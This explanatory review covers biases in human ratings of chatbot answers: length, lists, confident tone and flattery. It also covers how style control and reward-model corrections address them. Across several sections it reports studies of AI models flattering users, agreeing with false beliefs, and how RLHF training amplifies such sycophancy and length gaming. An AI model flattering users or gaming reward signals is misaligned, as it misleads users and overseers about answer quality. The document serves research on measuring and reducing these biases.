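Writing takes effort, so people usually write more when they have more to say. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, tested this with descriptions of 5,000 photographs. They measured each description's specificity by how well an image-matching program could use it to pick out the right photograph from all the others. Longer descriptions were more specific when people had written them, but not when a language model had written or rewritten them. Trusting length may therefore work for human text but mislead people who rate AI answers.

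Kapur and colleagues also asked 30 people to choose between descriptions of the same photograph. In some pairs, both descriptions were the same length, but one was padded ("there are a total of three girls who are engaged in the activity") and the other combined details from several people's captions. Participants preferred the detailed version to both the padded one and the short original. Preferring the longer text is reasonable when the extra words add information.

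These participants could check the details against the photograph, but raters of factual answers often have nothing to check against. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 179 people estimate the chance that an AI's answer to a quiz question was correct. The researchers gave the AI's explanation three lengths and three levels of stated confidence, and balanced the nine versions so that each question appeared about equally often in each.

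People trusted answers more when they came with an explanation, and more still when the explanation was long, but they did not get better at spotting errors. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, where guessing would give 50%. The extra words raised belief in wrong answers about as much as in right ones. The experiment measured trust in single answers rather than preferences, but a rater choosing the more accurate of two answers has to make the same judgment.

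Long answers can also win votes without helping people. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers to clinical questions were longer than the losing ones, while preference scores were negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. In *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), students showed less understanding after longer replies from an AI tutor, but more after replies with concrete elaboration. Neither study varied length experimentally, and a tutor may write more for a student who is already confused. Still, the tutoring result suggests treating raters' preference for concrete elaboration as valid, but not their preference for length itself.

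### Formatting

A numbered list of things to try tonight is easier to use at bedtime than a dense paragraph. But a list can also make thin advice look organized, or break an argument into points with no visible connection.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one answer contained a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. Answers with lists may also be more complete, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of formatting. But when the researchers changed only the structure, the correlation between lists and human votes was substantially higher than in the existing data. Reward models strongly preferred the structured versions, and their choices matched people's more often on structure than on the other four properties.

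People seem to like lists for their own sake. The two sets of comparisons used different questions, and a list stands out more when nothing else differs, so we can't tell how much of the 65.5% comes from formatting alone. A developer should keep this preference in the data if the labels are meant to measure ease of use, but not if they are meant to measure accuracy.

Raters can prefer a well-presented answer overall even when they find no advantage in its details. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants reviewed a human's and an AI's comments on ableist language. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally often, but 43.9% preferred the AI overall and 23.4% preferred the human. The paper attributes the difference to the AI's style and structure, which is plausible, although the study did not vary them separately.

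### Confidence

People who know a subject usually sound surer than people who are guessing, so listeners reasonably treat confidence as evidence. A language model can sound confident whether or not its answer is right.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided early evidence that an assertive tone misleads raters. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of workers marked specific errors in the answers, and another scored overall quality. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Workers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the workers thought there were more.

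The comparison has two weaknesses. The checkers knew the hypothesis, and the instruction to be cautious changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. It made answers shorter, with fewer facts that could be wrong, and raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left the refusals out of their main analysis but could not remove the difference in content.

Steyvers and colleagues controlled the tone more directly by opening each answer with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People trusted the answers less with each step down in confidence. The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of the model's own estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct. In the cases where the phrase happened to match that estimate, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

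Raters reasonably respond to confidence, which is useful when it is honest. Raters told to ignore it would also ignore a justified warning such as "I'm not sure this dose is safe". But they usually can't tell whether a model's confidence is justified, because that depends on the model's record over many answers and they see only two.

### Agreement and flattery

An answer can agree with a user because the user is right, or because agreement pleases a user who is wrong. AI researchers call the second kind sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Many later papers cite this finding as one reason chatbots flatter people.

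*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) re-examines that dataset and two others. An AI grader scored how far each answer challenged or validated the user, and separately judged whether the user's claim deserved validation. The last column of this table leaves out pairs with equally agreeable answers, the most common kind in every dataset.

| Dataset | Who judged | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | How often the more agreeable answer won |
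|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Workers in the role of a user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. In Anthropic's data and on Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer led by more than 14 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that people generally vote for flattery.

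That conclusion fits some groups of raters better than others. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 in Anthropic's data, but trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena visitors therefore did reward undeserved agreement on subjects where people are perhaps most invested in being right. The three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so we can't attribute the difference to the raters alone. The agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways.

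Experiments avoid that last problem by randomly assigning whether the AI agrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments, with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a conflict in which most people thought the user was in the wrong, then read an AI's response that either took the user's side or didn't. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. In both, people rated the quality of the sycophantic responses about 9% higher. They also became more convinced that they (or the user they were reading about) had been right, and less willing to apologize or make amends. If the goal is advice that helps people get along, the ratings favored the worse responses.

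People choose agreement even when they can compare it with the alternatives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. These people were especially likely to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

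Tone may explain part of these preferences. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. People were less satisfied with the version told to put accuracy before agreement than with the version given no special instructions (an average of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41), and they rated it lower for respect and trust. In separate tests, after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the version told to prioritize accuracy gave the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without special instructions.

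Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed warmth along with agreement, so participants may have disliked the manner of the disagreement rather than the disagreement itself. A study could separate the two by testing four versions: warm and agreeing, warm and disagreeing, cool and agreeing, and cool and disagreeing. If people rate warm disagreement as highly as warm agreement, developers can train models to disagree warmly without losing approval. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants did not rate the two versions told to be more sycophantic significantly higher than the ordinary model, which suggests a limit to how much flattery can raise ratings.

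### Agreement depends on the rater

The effect of agreement differs from that of length or lists because it depends on who is reading. Suppose two answers to a political question are equally good but take opposite sides, and each rater adds *b* to the score of the answer that shares their view. In a pool split 50/50, half the raters push one way and half the other, so the pushes cancel on average. In a pool split 70/30, the majority's answer gains

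0.7*b* − 0.3*b* = 0.4*b*.

If *b* is 0.5, this is a push of 0.2, which turns an even vote into about 55 to 45. Recruiting a balanced pool or giving both sides equal total weight would remove it, but the developer would need to know each rater's view on each disputed question. The correction is also appropriate only if the developer wants to measure the quality of the answers. If the developer wants to know which position the public favors, the majority's preference for its own side is what the study should measure.

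Praise that every rater enjoys doesn't cancel out. If a sentence such as "What a thoughtful question!" adds *f* for every rater, the push is 0.7*f* + 0.3*f* = *f*, and any other mix of raters would give the same result.

When people judge answers to their own prompts, agreement has the same effect as this universal praise. The rater shares the view in the prompt, so the answer that agrees with it always gains the full *b*, even in a perfectly balanced population. A reward model trained on these votes can learn to agree with whoever is asking.

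If strangers from the 70/30 population judge instead, agreeing with the prompt's author gains 0.4*b* when the author is in the majority and loses 0.4*b* when the author is in the minority. The average gain over all prompts is 0.7 × 0.4*b* − 0.3 × 0.4*b* = 0.16*b*. Using strangers removes most of the reward for agreeing with the author, but strangers still reward agreeing with the majority. When nearly everyone holds a misconception, they reward agreeing with it almost as much as an author who holds it would.

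### When a rewrite changes more than one thing

Recent studies show that it is difficult to shorten a text without changing anything else. The words that look dispensable often express doubt. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese videos mainly removed conversational hedges. If raters trusted the shorter version of such a text more, a researcher could mistake the effect of lost hedges for a preference for brevity.

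Shortening can also remove substance. Han (2026), in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, trained a model to write in a plainer style, which cut the typical answer from about 1,480 characters to about 150. Nothing in the training concerned financial advice, yet risk warnings in answers about investments, such as the warning that investors can lose their money, became about 22 percentage points less common. When Han assigned the original and retrained models the same length, the difference fell to between 3 and 5 points at 400 characters or more and disappeared at 200 or fewer. Most of the loss therefore came from writing less. (The figures are tentative, because Han could not confirm afterward which version of the model had produced each set of these answers.)

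Han also trained a version meant to stay short and keep its hedges. Its behavior on a test of social bias varied so much across three training runs that Han could not tell which feature of the shorter style had caused the changes on that test. Researchers can't rely on a simple instruction to preserve hedges.

Rewriting a text can lower its quality even when the length stays about the same. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) tested how shortening an AI agent's record of its own reasoning affects its later work. As a control, the researchers paraphrased the records to within 10% of their original length. The agent completed 68 of 69 tasks with the original records but only 59 with the paraphrased ones. Rewording alone had lowered quality, so the control could not isolate the effect of length. These records were notes for a machine rather than answers for a person, but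 a preference study needs the same control.

Researchers can catch some of these problems before any rater sees the text:

- **Strict instructions.** *VoirDire* (2026) tells the rewriting model to remove only redundancy and filler and to "keep every fact, number, name and claim", then checks the result against set limits.
- **A comparison with plain cutting.** *Beyond Truncation* (2026) counts a method of shortening as successful only if it keeps more of the content than simply stopping the original at the same length.
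- **Two kinds of length difference.** *Judging the Judges* (2026) pairs some answers with padded copies and others with copies that lack the final part. A judge who likes length will choose the longer text in both cases, but one who likes completeness will reject the padding and still prefer the full answer to the cut one.

The last test was designed for AI judges but would work equally well for people. The order of the double rewrite from *RATE* matters. If the model lengthens an answer first and then shortens it, a warning may disappear only from the short version. If it shortens first, a warning lost at that stage will usually be missing from both versions, which keeps the comparison fair. But the result then applies to answers without the warning, which may not be the ones the developer cares about.

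A clean experiment also measures only the effect of the change it made. Padding an answer with filler shows how raters respond to filler, but adding a third worked example might have a very different effect. A developer who subtracts the effect of padding from every long answer's score would also penalize useful detail.

### Partial remedies

A developer can keep length from deciding votes by comparing answers of similar length, as Kapur and colleagues did with their padded and detailed descriptions. The method of controlling length also matters. In their tests, a model told to be as concise as possible wrote more specific descriptions than one limited to 200 characters, even at the same length. A hard limit may cut the text off, while a model asked to be concise can shorten the description by selecting what to include.

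Matching answers by length has a drawback, because the right length can range from one line to a page depending on the question. If both answers about sleep have 150 words, the votes can't show whether people would have preferred 20. The reward model then learns nothing about length from these pairs, so how it scores length will depend on what it learned from other data.

Asking about accuracy and style separately does not always keep the two judgments apart. The assertive tone misled workers in Hosking and colleagues' study even though they were answering a separate question about factual errors. The researchers also inserted some answers that belonged to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also showed a halo effect by marking them as less factual, although an irrelevant statement can be true.

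Separate questions still help researchers find out what drives a preference, as the sentence-by-sentence scores did in the study of ableist language. A stricter approach would be to give one group of raters only a plain list of the claims in each answer, without its tone or layout, and have them check those claims. But extracting the claims is another rewrite that can drop a hedge.

Raters also need the means to check what they read. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments mostly lacked specialist knowledge. When they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of the same questions. Sharma and colleagues gave raters pairs of answers, one correcting a common misconception and the other defending it convincingly, and did not let them look anything up. Most raters preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the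 misconception was harder to recognize.

Reference material from outside the answer would help with such cases, but the answer's own explanation is no substitute. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. When the AI gave a wrong answer with an explanation, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time.

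Expert raters can recognize a confidently stated error without looking it up, so they are the best remedy where mistakes are serious and sources are hard to read. But length, formatting and flattery can still sway them. A doctor who spots a wrong dose may still prefer the more neatly formatted of two correct answers, and may like jargon that a patient can't follow.

Using raters who did not write the prompt is the simplest protection against agreement bias, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, a language model wrote the opinions in the prompts, and human raters chose the flattering answer only about half the time, while AI judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. But participants in Cheng and colleagues' first experiment read about somebody else's conflict, and they still rated the sycophantic response higher, by about the same percentage as people discussing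 their own. The researchers had asked them to take the user's perspective, which may have brought the bias back. Instructions such as "choose the answer you would want if you had asked this" could do the same.

Strangers are also worse at judging whether an answer meets the author's needs. A developer could therefore have the author judge whether the answer was useful, have a stranger with sources judge whether it was true, and then decide how much each judgment should count.

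## When should a content-tied bias be modeled, and when accepted?

A developer should model a content-tied bias when the property behind it is not part of the target and evidence other than the votes shows how large the bias is. Without that evidence, it is usually better to leave the property's effect in the scores and publish how much the scores depend on it. If a property can win votes for false or harmful answers, and someone can check those answers, the developer should use the check instead of the vote.

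### How style control works

Style control is the usual way to model the effects of length and formatting in a ranking of models. It works like this:

1. For each vote, measure how much the two answers differ in length, bold text, headings and lists.
2. Divide each difference by its standard deviation across all votes, which puts the features on a common scale.
3. Add the differences to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate everything together:

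   logit P(A preferred) = (*r*_A − *r*_B) + λ·(length difference) + γ·(bold difference) + …

4. Rank the models by the scores *r*, which now describe a comparison between answers of equal length and formatting.

Suppose model X's answers are 600 words longer than model Y's on half of their shared prompts and the same length on the rest. X wins 67% of votes when its answer is longer and 53% when the lengths match, so 60% overall. The fit attributes the difference between 67% and 53% to length, at about 0.1 log-odds per 100 words, and X's lead over Y shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.1.

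As we saw earlier, votes can't separate length from quality if every answer has its own free score. Style control avoids this problem by giving each model a single score for all its answers, but this assumes that X's answers are no better, relative to Y's, on the prompts where X writes more. If X's answers are longer on some prompts because they contain more useful content, part of the 67% reflects quality.

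Dubois and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, using a regression to correct for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang then adapted the idea to Chatbot Arena to correct for formatting as well as length.

### What the correction changed on Compar:IA

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied style control to about 137,000 votes on 116 models from the French site Compar:IA. They measured only the text that was visible when the user voted. This table gives the increase in the odds of winning for each standard deviation of difference in a feature:

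| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

A 19% increase in the odds turns an even vote into about 54 to 46, and an 11% increase turns it into about 53 to 47. The estimates mostly shrink from left to right because long answers also tend to contain more bold text, headings and lists, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes the effects of whatever accompanies it. Even the last column doesn't give the effect of adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer, since correctness and other unmeasured qualities may also vary with formatting.

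The size of these biases also varies widely between situations, so a single coefficient will correct some votes too much and others too little. Among shorter answers, one standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with 6% among longer ones. For bold text, the increase was 16% when the user had sent one message and 3% in longer conversations.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the site's live leaderboard, which uses a different set of votes, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

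The adjusted order would seem more plausible to many people, which is weak evidence for it because their judgment rests on what they already believed. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI ability, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they tried, though chance could explain each of the differences. Neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models, so we can't use this comparison to judge whether their large moves were improvements.

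These results give no evidence that adjusted rankings track capability better. They also don't prove that the adjustment failed, because a ranking could become a better measure of helpfulness without matching scores on science and coding tests more closely. The models that used the most formatting fell the most, with a correlation of −0.98, which would happen whether the adjustment removed a bias or a real strength.

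### How a correction can overshoot

In an earlier example, one answer was 100 words longer than the other, and the votes gave it a lead of 0.9, of which 0.4 came from length. We treated the whole 0.4 as bias. Now suppose 0.3 of it reflects useful information in the extra words, such as a warning about sleeping pills. The longer answer's real lead is then 0.8, and only 0.1 is bias.

Without any correction, a developer estimates the long answer's lead over its shorter rival at 0.9, when the true lead is 0.8. Subtracting the entire length effect gives 0.5, which is too low by 0.3. This larger error can also reverse a ranking. If a third answer is as short as the rival but better than it by 0.6, the long answer should rank above the third. It does so without the correction, but the correction puts it below, because its estimated lead over the rival falls to 0.5.

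In general, if a share *u* of a length effect *L* is useful and the developer removes a share *c* of the effect, then

error in the lead = (1 − *c* − *u*)·*L*.

Removing the whole effect leaves an error of −*uL*, and removing none of it leaves an error of (1 − *u*)*L*. Full correction is therefore more accurate than no correction only if more than half of the effect is bias.

The developer cannot learn *u* from the votes, but an experiment with padded answers can help, because any effect of filler is bias. If 100 words of filler add 0.1, the developer has a reason to subtract 0.1 and keep the other 0.3, at least for answers whose extra words look as impressive as the filler.

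Without such an experiment, a developer can report results under both extreme assumptions. In the example, the long answer leads its rival by 0.5 to 0.9, so it wins under either assumption, but whether it beats the third answer depends on the correction. The true difference can still fall outside the reported range if the estimated length effect is wrong. Zilinskas and colleagues similarly recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

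### When length is part of the result

Controlling for length is also a mistake when length is one of the effects a study is meant to measure. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, a researcher who compares only patients with the same blood pressure could conclude that the drug does nothing.

The choice between modeling and accepting a content-tied bias matters in an experiment by Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026). For *PRISM-X*, they brought back 530 contributors to the PRISM dataset two years later and had them compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was an unchanged Llama model. The researchers had trained another on the preferences of all PRISM contributors, and a third on the same preferences with an adjustment for each person. The fourth received a written description of the user. Participants typed a prompt, saw all four answers and picked one.

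| Version | Average length of first answer | Log-odds of being chosen, relative to the unchanged model | Part that length predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 306 characters | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on everyone's preferences | 355 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Trained with a personal adjustment | 355 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Given a description of the user | 262 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

The last column is a rough calculation based on the study's estimate that each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. The researchers' own regressions gave similar results. When they included length, the model trained on everyone's preferences lost much of its advantage, while the personally adjusted model kept a significant lead.

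The right figure depends on the question. All four chatbots answered the same prompts, so 0.27 is a fair estimate of how much more people liked the model trained on everyone's preferences. Its longer answers are part of the training's effect, so subtracting the effect of length would understate how much people preferred the model.

The adjusted figure is useful for judging whether training did anything besides lengthen the answers. But it requires the further assumption that nothing else makes an answer both longer and more popular. A 355-character answer is longer than usual for the unchanged model, perhaps because there was more to say, so comparing it with a typical answer from the trained model may be unfair. A cleaner test would have every version write to the same length.

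In longer conversations, preference can also affect length, because people may write more to a chatbot they like and so receive more text. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at first answers to test whether length influenced choices.

### Do raters want what they reward?

A preference for long answers is easier to defend if people say they want long answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people said they valued with what they rewarded in the original PRISM data. Before using the chatbots, 1,396 participants rated the importance of seven qualities, including factuality, helpfulness and creativity. They then scored 29,347 answers.

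Length predicted scores better than any of the other 11 features the researchers measured, although the survey had no question about length. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the same increase in relevance to the prompt.

Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, so someone who asks for facts and rewards length may be using length as a sign of facts. The preference for length therefore doesn't show that people reward something they don't want. The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

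Participants' comments after each conversation are more direct evidence of what length they wanted. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their scores. The study estimates that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length almost no weight. So people do seem to want some of the length they reward.

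Two features of the study limit this conclusion. The rules for finding such requests caught only about one in five. PRISM's chatbots also had instructions to stay under 50 words, and their median answer had 57. Users who want more than 57 words may not want more than the 500 or so in a typical Compar:IA answer.

General statements of priorities were less informative. People who rated a quality as important did not, on average, give more weight to the text feature meant to represent it, although they did favor models that other participants perceived as strong on that quality. A developer who wants to know whether people endorse a preference for length should therefore ask about length, for example with a "too short / about right / too long" scale beside the vote. If people say they want detail but not flattery, their answers could justify keeping the preference for detail and removing the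 one for flattery.

### Why training enlarges a small bias

A bias of 0.2 shifts a score by 0.2 in a ranking of models, but it can have a much larger effect in training, because training makes high-scoring answers more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the ideal case, as in the earlier example of comforting answers, a score advantage multiplies the odds of the favored answer by a factor that depends on β, which measures how strongly training pushes toward reward (1/λ in that example).

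Suppose a user states a false belief, and answers that agree with it score *b* higher than answers that correct it but are otherwise equal. Then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β*b*).

Take a bias of 0.2, which turns an even vote into 55 to 45, and a model that agrees with the false belief 20% of the time before training:

| Strength of training (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
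|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

If the initial model never agreed with the belief, training would have no agreement to amplify. And if corrections scored higher than agreement, stronger training would make agreement rarer.

Real scores vary among both agreeing answers and corrections, so training makes agreement more common when agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones. Comparing the two groups' average scores is enough to predict whether agreement will rise or fall if training is weak. Strong training can increase agreement even when corrections score better on average, if a few flattering answers have extremely high scores.

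To measure how often reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, drawing more answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

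PRISM-X showed similar changes in models trained on real preferences. An AI grader scored the trained versions 0.5 points higher on a ten-point scale of sycophancy, and 0.6 points higher for acting like a friend rather than a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers accounted for length. PRISM's designers had tried to keep the answers used as training data below 50 words, but longer answers still won votes, and the trained models wrote more than the unchanged model.

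### Correcting the reward model

Because of this amplification, developers often try to remove a bias from the reward model before training. The simplest correction is a length penalty. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) proposes adjusting a reward model's neurons for five kinds of bias at once. It compares this method with a penalty of 0.001 points per character, which lowers the score by one point for every 1,000 extra characters.

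A penalty can reduce one bias and increase another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with penalties of different strengths. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty neither lowered accuracy nor raised confidence.

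According to the researchers, a model under pressure to be brief drops its hedges because hedges take up words and reward models score confident answers higher. Accuracy may also drop simply because shorter answers leave a model less room to work something out.

A correction can also succeed on one set of answers and fail on another. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a correction meant to weaken the correlation between length and reward instead strengthened it from 0.37 to 0.44 for one reward model on unfamiliar data. Lamparth and colleagues retested another published correction on five reward models. Across all answers, it cut the average strength of the correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favored shorter answers, and for three of those four the correlation with length was stronger than before.

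Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction to a reward model from one that overshoots or shifts the problem to another property. Whether a correction succeeds also depends on the answers the trained model later writes. None of 30 published works on such corrections reported the evidence needed to establish success. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers to optimize at least two different language models against the corrected reward model, then check the resulting answers for length, confidence and sycophancy as well as accuracy.

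Other researchers use ideas from causal inference to train a reward model to ignore certain properties. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model's internal summary of an answer into two parts and lets only one of them affect the score. This raised accuracy from 59.7% to 62.3% on dialogue datasets not used in training.

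They also tested the method by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. A standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on altered test data, while theirs lost 1.7. The phrase is a much simpler cue than agreement with a user's mistaken belief, so the test provides little evidence about real sycophancy.

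The method has a more basic limit. Preference labels are its only evidence about which properties deserve a reward, so it can't distinguish a property that raters should value from one they merely favor. Yang and colleagues assume that length should be ignored, and they count it as a success that their scores for mathematical solutions hardly vary with length. But if longer solutions are more often wrong, a reward model that ignores length loses useful information about correctness.

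In a simulation, Fokoué (2026, *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*) makes the same assumption explicitly. A hidden factor makes answers better and longer, while people's preferences depend only on content. A standard regression, given length and an imperfect measure of content, assigns length a weight of 0.53. The causal method assigns it about zero, which is correct because Fokoué set the true effect to zero "by construction". The simulation therefore can't show how the method would behave where extra length has value.

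The simulation shows why a useful clue can become dangerous in training. Length helps predict quality there because the same hidden factor drives both, but it stops helping once a model learns to lengthen its answers without improving them.

Developers can add information that the votes lack by constructing new training pairs. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes two kinds. In the first, a language model edits an answer to change mainly one quality that should matter, such as accuracy, and the better version is labeled as preferred. In the second, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. These ties would train a reward model that favors bullet points to give them no credit when the content is irrelevant. But they don't settle how much bullet points should count in a relevant answer, and someone still has to decide which qualities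 matter.

Raters' reasons can also show which feature they care about. If raters always prefer a robot that picks up a large red box over one that picks up a small blue box, their votes can't show whether size or color matters, but the reason "because it picks up the large box" can. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with simulated robots, using such reasons made reward models up to 1.5 times as accurate when the test conditions changed.

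This may work less well for text, because people don't always name the property that swayed them. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people's reasons closely matched the qualities they perceived but were only weakly related to measured features such as length. A rater swayed by length would probably write "more informative", and a reward model trained on that reason could still reward length.

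### Choosing between the three

Modeling works best when the developer can measure a property and is sure it does not belong in the target. The fixed opening phrase in Yang and colleagues' test is an easy case. Length and formatting are harder because some of their effect is deserved, so the developer needs edited pairs to estimate how much to remove. For a reward model, the developer should also test the correction after training, as Lamparth and colleagues advise.

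Accepting the bias makes sense when the property is part of what people want, or when nobody can tell how much of its effect is deserved. If the target is how much people enjoy using a chatbot, a preference for bold text may need no correction. A public ranking can include both raw and adjusted scores so readers can see which models' ranks depend on the adjustment. The publisher should still say which properties raise a model's rank, because companies may add bold text to their models' answers to climb the ranking.

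Publishing two sets of scores is not enough in training, because the developer has to choose a single reward, and optimization can turn a small error in it into a large change in behavior. The developer can limit the damage by training less strongly against the reward model and stopping when length, confidence or sycophancy starts to rise, but this also gives up some of the improvement the labels could have provided.

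When an answer can be checked and a wrong one could do harm, checking it is better than modeling or accepting the bias. A program can test whether code runs, and a pharmacist can check a dose. A well-designed check gives no credit for a confident tone or for agreeing with the user, so training has no such bias to amplify. A poorly specified check can still reward the wrong thing, as when code tests miss an important case, but the developer can find and add that case.

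Sycophancy shows how verification and modeling can work together. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreeing with a user's false belief that keeps training from making such agreement more common. Agreeing with users who are right carries no penalty. In the earlier example, the penalty would be 0.2, equal to the bias. The researchers did not test the penalty in training, and it depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when an answer only implies that the belief is true. It also requires knowing which beliefs are false, and no check can establish that for many questions about morals or relationships.
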